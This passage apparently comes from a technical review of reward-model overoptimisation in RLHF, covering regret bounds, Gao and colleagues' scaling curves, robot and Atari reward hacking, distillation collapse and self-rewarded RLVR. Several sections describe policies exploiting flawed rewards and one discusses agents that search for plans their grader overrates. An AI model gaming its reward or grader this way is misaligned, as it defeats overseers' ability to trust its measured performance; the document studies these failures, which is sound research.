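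Choosing the response with the highest $\hat r$ is one such policy. The chosen response is therefore worth, on average, what the proxy predicts, for any amount of data or optimisation. With no data, $\hat r$ equals $\mu$ for every response, so there is nothing to optimise. Aouad and colleagues use the equality only as a step in their proof, but it implies that scarce data alone is not enough for exploitation. The reward model must also be overconfident, meaning that its scores vary more across responses than the data justifies.

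The case with $s=2$ confirms this. The expected true value of a response with score $u$ is $u/5$, so correcting the reward model's score for its errors gives $7.25/5 = 1.45$ for the winner, which is what the winner is worth. The correction doesn't change which response is picked here, because dividing every score by five keeps them in the same order.

When some scores are less reliable than others, the correction does change the choice. In the mixture of 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar responses, the right correction multiplies familiar responses' scores by 0.8 and unfamiliar ones' by 0.2. The highest corrected score then averages 2.87 among familiar responses and 1.12 among unfamiliar ones, so a familiar response is usually chosen and the loss disappears.

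Smith and Winkler recommend the same remedy to decision-makers, who should combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution of how valuable such options usually are, before ranking the options. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the prior has to come from somewhere. If it's wrong, the corrected scores are wrong too, and a search over many options will favour those for which the prior is most mistaken. The equality in the proof has the same weakness, because it assumes the right distribution of rewards and the right model of the judges' mistakes. It also fails if the policy's choice depends on facts about quality that aren't in the data.

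This condition is also easy to confuse with a weaker one, that errors average zero at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model that meets only the weaker condition. It is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for mediocre ones, whose true value $V$ is between $-1$ and $1$. The noise has a variance of 4, so a score above 6 is around a million times more likely to come from a mediocre response with a lucky error than from a response that is really worth that much. According to Kwa and colleagues, the average true value falls to zero as selection becomes stricter. A direct calculation puts the limit at 1, the top of the noisy range. Either way, the average stays bounded, whereas independent errors of the same kind would let it grow indefinitely. The reward model would be safe to optimise only if its errors averaged zero for a given score, not just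 for a given true value.

Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. When a reward model is trained on a single comparison, in which a judge preferred A to B, the Bradley–Terry penalty shrinks as the gap between their scores grows, so training without some restraint would widen the gap forever. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution and judges make mistakes at the rate the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the expected gap after that comparison is only about 0.73. Developers apply restraints, such as stopping early, but these match the expected gap only by luck. Aouad and colleagues' review cites a proof that a policy trained on the plain best-fitting reward can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds if the data covers the relevant responses well enough. A pessimistic reward model lowers its score below the expected value where it is uncertain.

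Overconfidence can also come from the way the developer prepares the data. The balanced batches in the grid simulation may have had this effect.

### Low average error, high regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on held-out data. They want low regret, where the policy with the highest proxy reward is nearly as good as the best available policy, but a low average error doesn't guarantee this.

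A reward model with a lower mean squared error can still pick worse responses, as two of the earlier examples show. The model with normal errors and $s = 0.5$ has a mean squared error of 0.25, while the one that adds 10 to one response in a thousand has a mean squared error of $0.001 \times 10^2 = 0.1$. But in a batch of 1,000, where the best response is worth 3.24 on average, the first model picks one worth 2.90 and the second picks one worth 1.37. The regret is therefore 0.34 for the first model and 1.87 for the second.

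The reason is that the two quantities average the errors over different responses. Write $V(\pi)$ and $U(\pi)$ for the average true value and proxy reward of a policy $\pi$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest proxy reward. Then

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = [V(\pi^*) - U(\pi^*)] + [U(\pi^*) - U(\hat\pi)] + [U(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest proxy reward. The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the proxy underrates the best policy plus the amount by which it overrates the policy that training found. The held-out data usually comes from the starting policy $\pi_0$ rather than from either of these.

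If the trained policy makes no response more than $C$ times as frequent as under $\pi_0$, its average absolute error is at most $C$ times the held-out average. Best-of-1,000 sampling can make a response up to 1,000 times as frequent. In the example with rare errors, the average absolute error under $\pi_0$ is 0.01, so the winner could be overrated by up to 10 on average, and the actual average is 6.3. Such a bound is useful only if the held-out error is extremely small or the policy barely moves. A KL penalty doesn't fix this, because it limits only the average log ratio between the two policies, so a few responses can still become vastly more frequent. In the heavy-tailed example, responses with an error above 1,000 went from one in a billion to one in a hundred at a KL divergence of 0.15.

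More data of the same kind reduces the average error much faster than it removes rare errors. A set of 600 comparisons covers 1,200 responses, and on average only about one would be of the kind the reward model overrates by 10. Even if the reward model fit the other 1,199 perfectly, the policy could still learn to produce the overrated kind.

### Errors over repeated steps

In these examples the policy makes one choice and gets one score, but an agent that gets a reward at every step can collect the same error many times. Suppose each prediction is off by about 0.03, as often too high as too low. Over 100 unrelated steps, these errors mostly cancel, and the total is off by around $0.03\sqrt{100} = 0.3$. If the agent instead finds one step that the reward model overrates by 0.03 and repeats it 100 times, the total is too high by $0.03 \times 100 = 3$. Training therefore favours repeating that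 step.

Repetition also makes smaller errors exploitable. When a reward model compares two finished responses, an error smaller than the difference in their true values can't change which one scores higher. With rewards at every step, the error only has to exceed what the honest behaviour earns per step, as in the loop example.

Longer tasks also give the agent more action sequences to choose from. With three possible actions at each step, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 steps. Most of these share steps with many others, so the number of independent errors is far smaller, but each additional step still adds places where the agent might find one.

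Language models in RLHF usually get a single score for a complete response, so errors don't add up from word to word. The main concern is selection among possible responses. Agents that receive rewards throughout a long task face both problems, and Aouad and colleagues expect overoptimisation to get worse as such agents become common.

### Agents that search for high ratings

An agent can use a learned reward while it acts as well as in training, by generating many plans, rating each one with an internal grader and carrying out the one with the highest rating. Some alignment researchers argue that this design is much more dangerous than using the same grader only for training. The agent's whole purpose is to find plans that the grader rates highly, and some of those ratings are mistakes. A more capable agent searches better, so it finds more of the mistakes. A simpler goal doesn't help much,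 because any learned grader will misjudge some plans.

Given an accurate simulation of the grid, a planner using the undertrained reward network could score all 3.5 billion action sequences and choose the most overrated loop before making a move. By contrast, a policy trained with the caregiver present learned only from moves it had tried, and only those that led to the green square were rewarded. If its training had stopped there, the network's errors elsewhere wouldn't have mattered, because the policy doesn't use the network when it acts.

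Those who make this argument add that a trained agent may come to pursue the outcome rather than the rating. Such an agent has no reason to look for flaws in its grader, just as a patient who wants to recover has no reason to fool the thermometer.

Critics reply that training carries a similar risk. If the reward is wrong in some training situations, the agent may learn to pursue something slightly different from the intended outcome, and a capable agent will pursue that just as effectively. Showing that graders have flaws doesn't settle which danger is greater. Critics also point out that a grader only has to be good enough that the agent can't find an error that lets it score higher than it would with an honest plan. An agent that considers only three plans may still exploit such an error if an earlier round of optimisation produced those plans, because the search for high-scoring plans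 happened in that round.

A third reply is that an agent could allow for its grader's mistakes. An agent that understood the optimizer's curse would expect its highest-rated plan to turn out worse than its rating, and could discount the rating or search fewer plans. This is the same correction for overconfidence, and it would work to the extent that the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty was right. However, an agent that cares only about the rating has no motive to correct it, so the motive would have to come from some other part of the agent that cares about the outcome.

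Gao and colleagues treated deliberate manipulation of the proxy as a separate category. They thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for it, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for stronger models. The loops on the grid didn't require this ability, because the learning algorithm found them by trying one move at a time. Stopping the training when the caregiver left would have prevented the loops, but it would also have prevented any further adaptation to new grids.

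## Experiments that vary how well the reward model is trained

If a reward model fails because it had too little training, more training should raise the best result a policy reaches and delay the point where the policy starts to get worse. To test this, an experimenter has to train many reward models that differ in only one respect, optimise a policy against each, and measure how good each policy's responses really are. The differences in quality can be small, so people would have to judge a very large number of responses.

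### A large model in place of the judges

Gao and colleagues avoided that cost by replacing the judges with a large reward model, whose scores serve as the gold reward. The policy writes two responses to the same prompt, the gold model scores both, and the experimenter records the higher-scoring one as preferred. The experimenter trains a smaller proxy model on these comparisons, without the scores, then optimises the policy against the proxy and has the gold model score the new responses. This makes it easy to change the number of comparisons, the size of the proxy or the amount of label noise, and to measure how each change affects the gold score.

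The gold model's score is the true score only by definition, though, so the design can't show where the gold model differs from people. Gao and colleagues point out that human labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to match what they want, and their experiments leave out this source of error. Mistakes shared by the proxy and gold models are also a bigger worry for their study, where both came from the GPT-3 family, than for the 2026 study by Aouad and colleagues, which used models from different families.

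### Two curves for the rise and fall of gold reward

Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth of them for testing, and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, they found that these two formulas described the gold reward well:

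$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and on the optimization method. The gold reward rises faster when $\alpha$ is higher and starts to fall sooner when $\beta$ is higher.

For best-of-$n$, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. It reaches zero at $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold reward peaks at 1 when $d = 2$. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 responses. At $d = 4$ the gold reward has fallen back to zero, and the selected responses are no better than those of the starting policy. A proxy with half the $\beta$ would peak at a KL divergence of 16 with a gold reward of 2.

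The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold reward is $\beta d^*$. It falls more slowly after the peak, returning to zero at about $2.7d^*$ instead of $2d^*$. The formula implies an infinitely steep rise at $d = 0$, so it can't be right very close to that point, but the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried fitted worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it in an experiment with up to 60,000, where it predicted the gold reward well. They couldn't fit the proxy reward satisfactorily with either method.

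Larger proxies did better. With 90,000 comparisons and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly logarithmically with its parameter count. In reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, so nearly all the benefit of a larger proxy came from a later and higher peak. Gao and colleagues interpret the $\beta$ term as mostly the effect of responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, and its decline as a gain in robustness.

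Policy size mattered less than expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also about the same. The experiment compared only two sizes, both far smaller than current models, so it is weak evidence about how a much more capable policy would behave.

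These curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest among 10 responses, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 responses, the highest proxy score went to a description of a tornado. That score was almost four times the sponge's, but the gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000 responses, the highest proxy score went to an answer about potholes, which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

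### What happened with the smallest datasets

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxies. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size barely beat chance at predicting the gold model's choices, and using one to pick the best of 1,000 responses did little better than picking at random. Above that threshold, more data gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization. Larger proxies generally improved faster with more data but didn't start improving at a much smaller number of comparisons. This contradicted some of the team's other internal results, so the threshold may be peculiar to the set-up.

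They then checked whether the small datasets had simply given the proxy too few training steps. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons take as many steps as one pass through 8,000. A model that gives both responses even odds has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ on held-out comparisons. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. The gold reward didn't change with the extra passes but rose substantially with the new data. At this scale, then, a reward model was undertrained because it had seen too few different comparisons.

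The results also weakly supported the rule that two proxies with the same held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss with a larger model or more data. However, all these proxies learned from the same kind of comparisons, and the rule fails badly in the robot experiments described below.

### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues couldn't describe the effect of data as neatly as the effect of proxy size. Aouad and colleagues studied the effect of data again in 2026 with newer models, to test their prediction that the attainable gain grows with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, a separate 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses, which formed 300 pairs. The test used 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses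 each.

For each trained proxy, Aouad and colleagues tried many values of $n$ up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward. They then fitted several formulas to the results from ten proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The table gives the $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a formula accounts for) of three of the fits for the smallest proxy.

| Labels | $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | $\ln M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ |
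|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| With noise | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |

The experiment rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. It separates $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from $\ln M$ much less clearly, because the two have nearly the same shape over this range. Going from 600 comparisons to 6,000, then 60,000, then 600,000 adds 0.42, 0.37 and 0.33 to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, while $\ln M$ rises by the same amount each time. For the smallest proxy, the two fits did not differ significantly. For the two larger proxies, trained on labels without noise, the predicted formula fitted significantly better. Under either formula, each further gain of similar size takes about ten times as many comparisons.

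For the noisy version, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random with the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to it. This changed 33.6% of the labels. The gold reward still grew roughly as predicted, but the fits were looser, with an $R^2$ between 0.947 and 0.963. The researchers suggest that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out.

The results showed no clear sign of the threshold at 2,000 comparisons. About three of the ten proxies were trained on that many or fewer, and a formula without a threshold fitted all ten closely. This may be because the newer proxies had learned much more about language before training on comparisons.

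Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The gain therefore reflects a wider range of prompts as much as a larger number of judgements. Collecting one comparison per prompt, up to 300,000 prompts, might produce a different curve.

Aouad and colleagues also used the gold reward to choose the best $n$, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do. The curve therefore shows the best result attainable with each amount of data, not what a developer would get by optimising for too long. The second optimisation method, tilting, imitated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to the high-scoring responses among the same 8,192. It gave nearly the same results, but it couldn't produce a response that the starting model hadn't written. They used no human labels and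 trained no policy, leaving both to future work.

### High accuracy on the wrong feature

The extra comparisons in these experiments covered new prompts and responses, so they corrected errors left by the smaller datasets. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose reward models failed despite a large dataset. The robots had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers used a hand-written true reward to label 52,326 comparisons between the movements of a skilled policy with various amounts of added noise. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained a new policy on the learned reward alone.

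| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

A policy could also fail because the learning algorithm didn't maximise the learned reward. Tien and colleagues ruled this out by scoring both policies with the learned reward. The failing policy scored higher in every task. In the reaching task, the failing policy folded its arm and spun, and it scored 45, while the policy that usually reached the target scored 3.4.

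The feeding robot shows how a reward model can be right about nearly every comparison and still mislead a policy. In the recorded movements, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. Let $x$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative if it is behind. A simplified true reward would be $-|x|$, and the learned one $-x$. Both rank 5 above 10 and 0 above 5. But at $-10$, the true reward is the same as at 10, while the learned reward is higher than at 0, where the spoon reaches the mouth. The policy learned to push the spoon towards the back of the head.

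More comparisons from the same source would mostly repeat the same approach from the front. Tien and colleagues found that the reward models were about as accurate on held-out comparisons as on their training data, and concluded that neither the amount of data nor the size of the network was the problem. This argument is indirect, because they didn't keep adding data until the policy stopped improving. But a shortage of ordinary comparisons probably doesn't explain the failures, since the models already predicted those comparisons well. In later experiments, some models with over 99% accuracy still produced poor policies.

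Tien and colleagues did improve the policy drastically by removing irrelevant inputs from the reward model. The true reward for reaching depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the movement, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. The more of these inputs they left in, the worse the policy did. Including them also led the policy much further from the reward model's training data. Removing them raised held-out accuracy slightly, so the original data contained some evidence against the wrong features. Across all the experiments, though, accuracy was a poor guide to the policy's performance, and a more accurate reward model sometimes produced a worse policy.

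By the definition used so far, these rewards are misspecified, but the labels were correct, and a few comparisons with the spoon behind the head might have exposed the error. The feeding robot is therefore a borderline case, like the Pong agent that learned only to avoid losing points. Tien and colleagues also recommend wider coverage and asking for feedback during learning.

### The same number of labels, gathered at a different time

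The Pong result comes from an experiment in which Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons either throughout training or only at the beginning. Both versions used 700 labels on simulated robots and, with minor exceptions, 5,500 on Atari games. The labels came from the game's own score, so they contained no human error. The version that used only early comparisons performed poorly. They explain that the situations the policy encounters change as it learns, so a reward model trained only at the start captures only part of the true reward.

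Because the number of labels stayed the same, this experiment is better evidence about cause than a comparison between small and large datasets. The normal version gathered labels quickly at first, then halved the rate each time the length of training doubled. This gave the policy a usable reward early on and kept some labels for the behaviour that came later.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents in nine games, first to imitate recordings of human play and then to learn from comparisons. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 from before training and the rest from during it. They then took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

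The new agent's reward model had finished training before the agent took its first step, yet the agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward models were still learning. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the runs plotted for those three games, the reward model's score climbed while the game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues had found that the reward models generally matched the true score well on the original agents' play. The new agent learned by a different route and found behaviour that the labels on their play hadn't covered.

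Such behaviour didn't last when the reward model kept learning. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips sent for comparison, received poor judgements, and lost its reward. Ibarz and colleagues saw performance drop temporarily while the reward model's score rose, especially with noisy labels, but they saw persistent reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped. Similarly, the agent's loops in the grid simulation persisted because nobody was still judging them.

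Fresh labels have limits. Without recordings of human play, the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra labels didn't help in Hero. An agent that never reaches the interesting parts of a game produces no clips of them to compare. Human judges also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring, and the resulting reward trapped it in repetitive, useless behaviour. More labels from the same judges could have made this worse.

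### Retraining the reward model in rounds

With language models, developers usually collect labels in batches. They optimise the policy for a while, have judges compare its latest responses, train a new reward model and start again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose that training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in each round and the distances add up, the gold reward is

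$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k.$$

The last term is the gain from working in rounds. At the distance where a single round would peak, the gold reward is $\beta d$, so $k$ rounds multiply it by $1 + \ln k$. Four rounds would give about 2.4 times the best result of one round. The gain comes entirely from the $\beta$ term, which fits the interpretation of $\beta$ as the loss from leaving the training data. Working in rounds doesn't reduce the loss from ordinary noise in the scores.

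This is a prediction that Gao and colleagues didn't test, and they expected the formula to break down for large $k$, since it would otherwise imply unlimited reward. For $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to stay the same, each new reward model has to be as good around the current policy as the first was around the starting policy. That probably takes a similar number of new comparisons in every round, so four rounds would use about four times as many labels. Part of the predicted gain may therefore come from having more labels rather than fresher ones.

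The later work by Aouad and colleagues doesn't settle this either. Their upper limit on what a given amount of data can achieve assumes that the pairs were chosen without knowledge of the rewards. In a second round, the earlier labels have already influenced what the policy writes, so the proof doesn't apply as it stands. They list this kind of data collection as future work.

The survey by Wang and colleagues describes more recent methods that update the evaluator along with the policy, including repeated rounds of preference learning and a language model that judges freshly sampled responses. Replacing the human judge saves labour, but if the policy and its evaluator learn from each other, they may develop the same errors, which further rounds may not correct. The Atari results are reassuring because the fresh labels came from the game's own score, which the agent's learning couldn't influence.

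### Stopping before the gold reward falls

A developer who can't improve the reward model can still stop optimising against it. If the gold reward follows one of the fitted curves, stopping at the peak keeps the whole gain. The location of the peak is usually unknown, but the curves imply that stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late. With reinforcement learning, stopping at half the peak distance keeps 85% of the maximum gain, while going to twice the distance keeps 61%. With best-of-$n$, the figures are 75% and zero.

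Gao and colleagues also compared early stopping with a KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping earlier would have done. At any given distance from that point, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings. If it holds more widely, a KL penalty limits the damage from a poor reward model but doesn't help the policy reach a higher gold reward.

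Several methods are meant to find the stopping point without a gold reward. Wang and colleagues list warning signs computed from the models' internal activity, such as outliers in a compressed representation of the responses. Early stopping can't recover a gain that the reward model never supported. In the Atari games, stopping in time would have avoided the collapse, but only fresh labels let the agent keep learning.

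### A teacher that scored faulty answers highly

A reward can be faulty even when nobody trained a separate reward model. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and a teacher model evaluates every token, or piece of a word, by how probable the teacher finds it at that point. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, show that this amounts to reinforcement learning with the teacher as the reward model. The weight of each token in the update is

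$$A = \ln \pi_T - \ln \pi_S,$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give it. A token that the student chose with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 0.59 if the teacher's probability is 0.9, and −1.61 if it is 0.1.

Cui and colleagues compared two pairs of models on competition mathematics. In the successful pair, the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. In the other, a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student that had not yet learned to follow instructions. By the end, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit, up from 4.1%, and 38% contained severe repetition. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own responses hit the limit, and none contained severe repetition. The training loss still settled as smoothly as in the successful run.

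Accuracy in the failed run rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, even though most of the student's responses became unusable. If accuracy is the gold reward, the collapse doesn't meet the strict definition of overoptimization. It still counts as reward hacking because the responses that training favoured were long, repetitive and nearly always wrong.

The fault was visible before training began. Cui and colleagues sorted the untrained student's responses into ten groups by the average weight the teacher gave them. In the successful pair, responses in the higher-weight groups were shorter and more often correct. In the other pair, they were more often overlong and repetitive, and hardly any were correct. These overlong, repetitive responses were rare at first, but training made them common. The teacher probably scored them highly because repetitive text is easy to predict. Once a sentence has appeared several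 times, a language model assigns a high probability to it appearing again, even if the model would never have started the repetition itself.

To test whether rewarding these responses caused the collapse, Cui and colleagues repeated the run without updating on any response that reached the length limit. They changed nothing else. The student began to drift in the same direction but then recovered, even though only about a tenth of the responses still contributed to the updates. Its average accuracy on four sets of competition problems was 13.2%, compared with 10.2% in the original run. This is fairly direct evidence that the collapse depended on continued reward for the faulty responses.

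Another run started from a student that had already learned to imitate example answers. This student rarely wrote the responses that the teacher overrated, and the collapse never began. Its final accuracy was higher, at 16.4%, but it was also stronger at the start, so the gain isn't all due to the lack of overrated responses.

Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern with larger teachers of 8 and 30 billion parameters. Excluding the overlong responses raised average accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with the 30-billion-parameter teacher and by 0.5 points with the 8-billion-parameter one, where accuracy fell on two of the four problem sets. The experiments used only small students and mathematical tasks, and the remedy works only for faults that are as easy to recognise as excessive length.

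### Which failures more data repaired

Reward models that had seen too few examples improved when trained on more comparisons of the same kind. This is clearest in the experiments with gold models, and it matches the grid simulation, where the full dataset kept the agent walking to its goal. The improvement was incomplete, since gold reward still peaked and then fell with 90,000 comparisons, and slow, since the gains grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data.

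More data of the same kind probably wouldn't have repaired the robots' reward models, because their data rarely separated the right feature from the wrong one. In the Atari games, 6,800 labels were enough for one agent but not for another that explored different behaviour. Continuing to label the agent's current behaviour prevented lasting failures, and the experiment by Christiano and colleagues suggests that this is not only because the reward model gets more labels. The amount of data a reward model needs therefore depends on which states the policy will visit, so it is hard to know in advance whether a fixed dataset is large enough.

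The distillation failure differs from the others because a stronger teacher favoured the same kind of faulty response. The remedies there changed which responses the student could learn from and left the reward unchanged. None of these experiments compares fresh labels with an equal number of additional old ones in a language model, and the largest study of data quantity used no human judgements. The case for continuous labelling in language models therefore rests mainly on experiments with games and simulated robots, and on the untested prediction by Gao and colleagues.

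## Language models trained on rewards they give themselves

Apart from the distillation teacher, the rewards in those experiments came from labels that people, game scores or larger models had supplied. Developers of language models have also tried to do without labels. The model answers a question several times, and a formula turns its own outputs into the rewards for reinforcement learning. This would be very useful if it worked, because true answers are expensive to collect and become harder to obtain as models approach expert ability. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested five such rewards. Accuracy typically rose at first and then fell, even while the reward kept rising. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally means checking each answer against a known one.)

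### Four rewards that need no labels

Self-certainty rewards a model for concentrating its probability on few tokens. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in a method called Intuitor. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the model's distribution over the next token and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a divergence of 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. Which of the four tokens the model then writes makes no difference to that term.

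Sequence probability is the probability that the model gives to its whole response:

$$r(x,y) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Majority voting uses only the final answers. The model writes $N$ responses to the same question, and each response gets a reward of 1 if its answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise.

The fourth reward is the model's own verdict. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show an evaluator the problem, the solution and the question $q$, "Is the answer correct?" The evaluator can be the model under training or another model. The reward is

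$$r(x,y) = \ln \pi_E(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, q),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the evaluator's probability. It is −0.69 if the evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 50% and −0.01 if it gives 99%. The model can't raise this reward just by writing a higher grade. It has to write a solution after which "Yes" is more probable.

Unlike an undertrained reward model, these rewards are never fitted to the task. Using them assumes that confidence, agreement or a favourable verdict goes with correctness. How often this is true depends on what the model learned earlier, and further unlabelled questions provide no evidence for correcting the assumption where it is wrong. The rewards are therefore closer to misspecified than to undertrained. They also change as the policy changes, unless the evaluator is a separate model or a frozen copy.

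### How majority voting sharpens a distribution

He and colleagues explain these methods as sharpening, which means that training makes the model's initially preferred answers more and more probable. Their derivation starts from the usual RLHF objective, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If the reward stays fixed, the policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

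where $\pi$ is the starting policy and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under majority voting the reward is 1 or 0. Training therefore multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, multiplies the others by 1, and then rescales. If the majority answer started with probability $p$, it ends with

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

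Suppose that a model gives a wrong answer to some question 50% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 20%. With $\beta = 1$, the wrong answer's weight becomes $0.5 \times 2.718 = 1.359$ and the total weight becomes 1.859, so its probability rises to 73%. The model then votes again, starting from the new policy. If each round reaches the optimum and the vote reflects the true probabilities, the results are:

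| Round | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 16.1% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The first column of probabilities is also the average reward, which nearly doubles while accuracy falls from 30% to almost zero. If the right answer had started at 50%, accuracy would have risen to 99.3% under the same calculation.

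In practice, training takes one gradient step per vote, so each step covers only part of this distance. He et al. proved that the majority answer's probability still converges to 1 if the same answer keeps winning and every update raises its share. On four mathematics problems, with 1,024 responses per vote, the majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% to more than 98% in 50 updates.

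With fewer responses, the right answer sometimes wins the vote. If the model in the example wrote only eight responses and the other wrong answers rarely coincided, the right answer would win about 26% of the first votes, counting half the ties. A few early wins could then make it the leading answer. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems separately, using the average log-probability of each response as the reward, training changed whether the model's most probable answer was correct in 3 cases. In the other 22, it only strengthened the initial preference.

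The proof covers only majority voting. For the other rewards, He and colleagues sketch an argument that the same loop arises because more probable responses earn more reward. Self-certainty doesn't fit this argument exactly, because an improbable response can also pass through very concentrated next-token distributions and so score highly. He and colleagues still expect it to sharpen the model, since it penalises spreading probability across many tokens.

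### Short answers, repetition and slow decline

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Early in training, the run rewarded by majority vote matched or beat an otherwise identical run that used the true answers. Later it showed overoptimization in the strict sense, with the majority reward continuing to rise while accuracy on the competition problems fell.

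He and colleagues varied four training settings for each of the five rewards, and nearly every combination eventually declined. Even with the most stable choice for every setting, majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. A small KL penalty delayed the decline by only around 40 steps. Collecting more responses per vote should make the vote more reliable, but it led to earlier collapse. Runs with 32 responses collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole pass. He and colleagues suggest that a larger sample favours the current majority more consistently and so speeds up the sharpening.

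The rewards failed in different ways:

- Sequence probability led to very short answers. Every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1, so ten tokens at 90% each earn 0.35, and a hundred tokens need 99% each to earn about the same.
- Two rewards that average certainty over the response, one using entropy and the other log-probability, led to repetition. Averaging removes the penalty for length, so repetitive text scores well, as it did with the distillation teacher.
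- Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly. Neither collapsed within one pass through the problems.

He and colleagues think that dividing by length would probably fix sequence probability's bias towards short answers. But this adjustment gives the average log-probability, and their own results suggest that using it might just replace one failure with the other.

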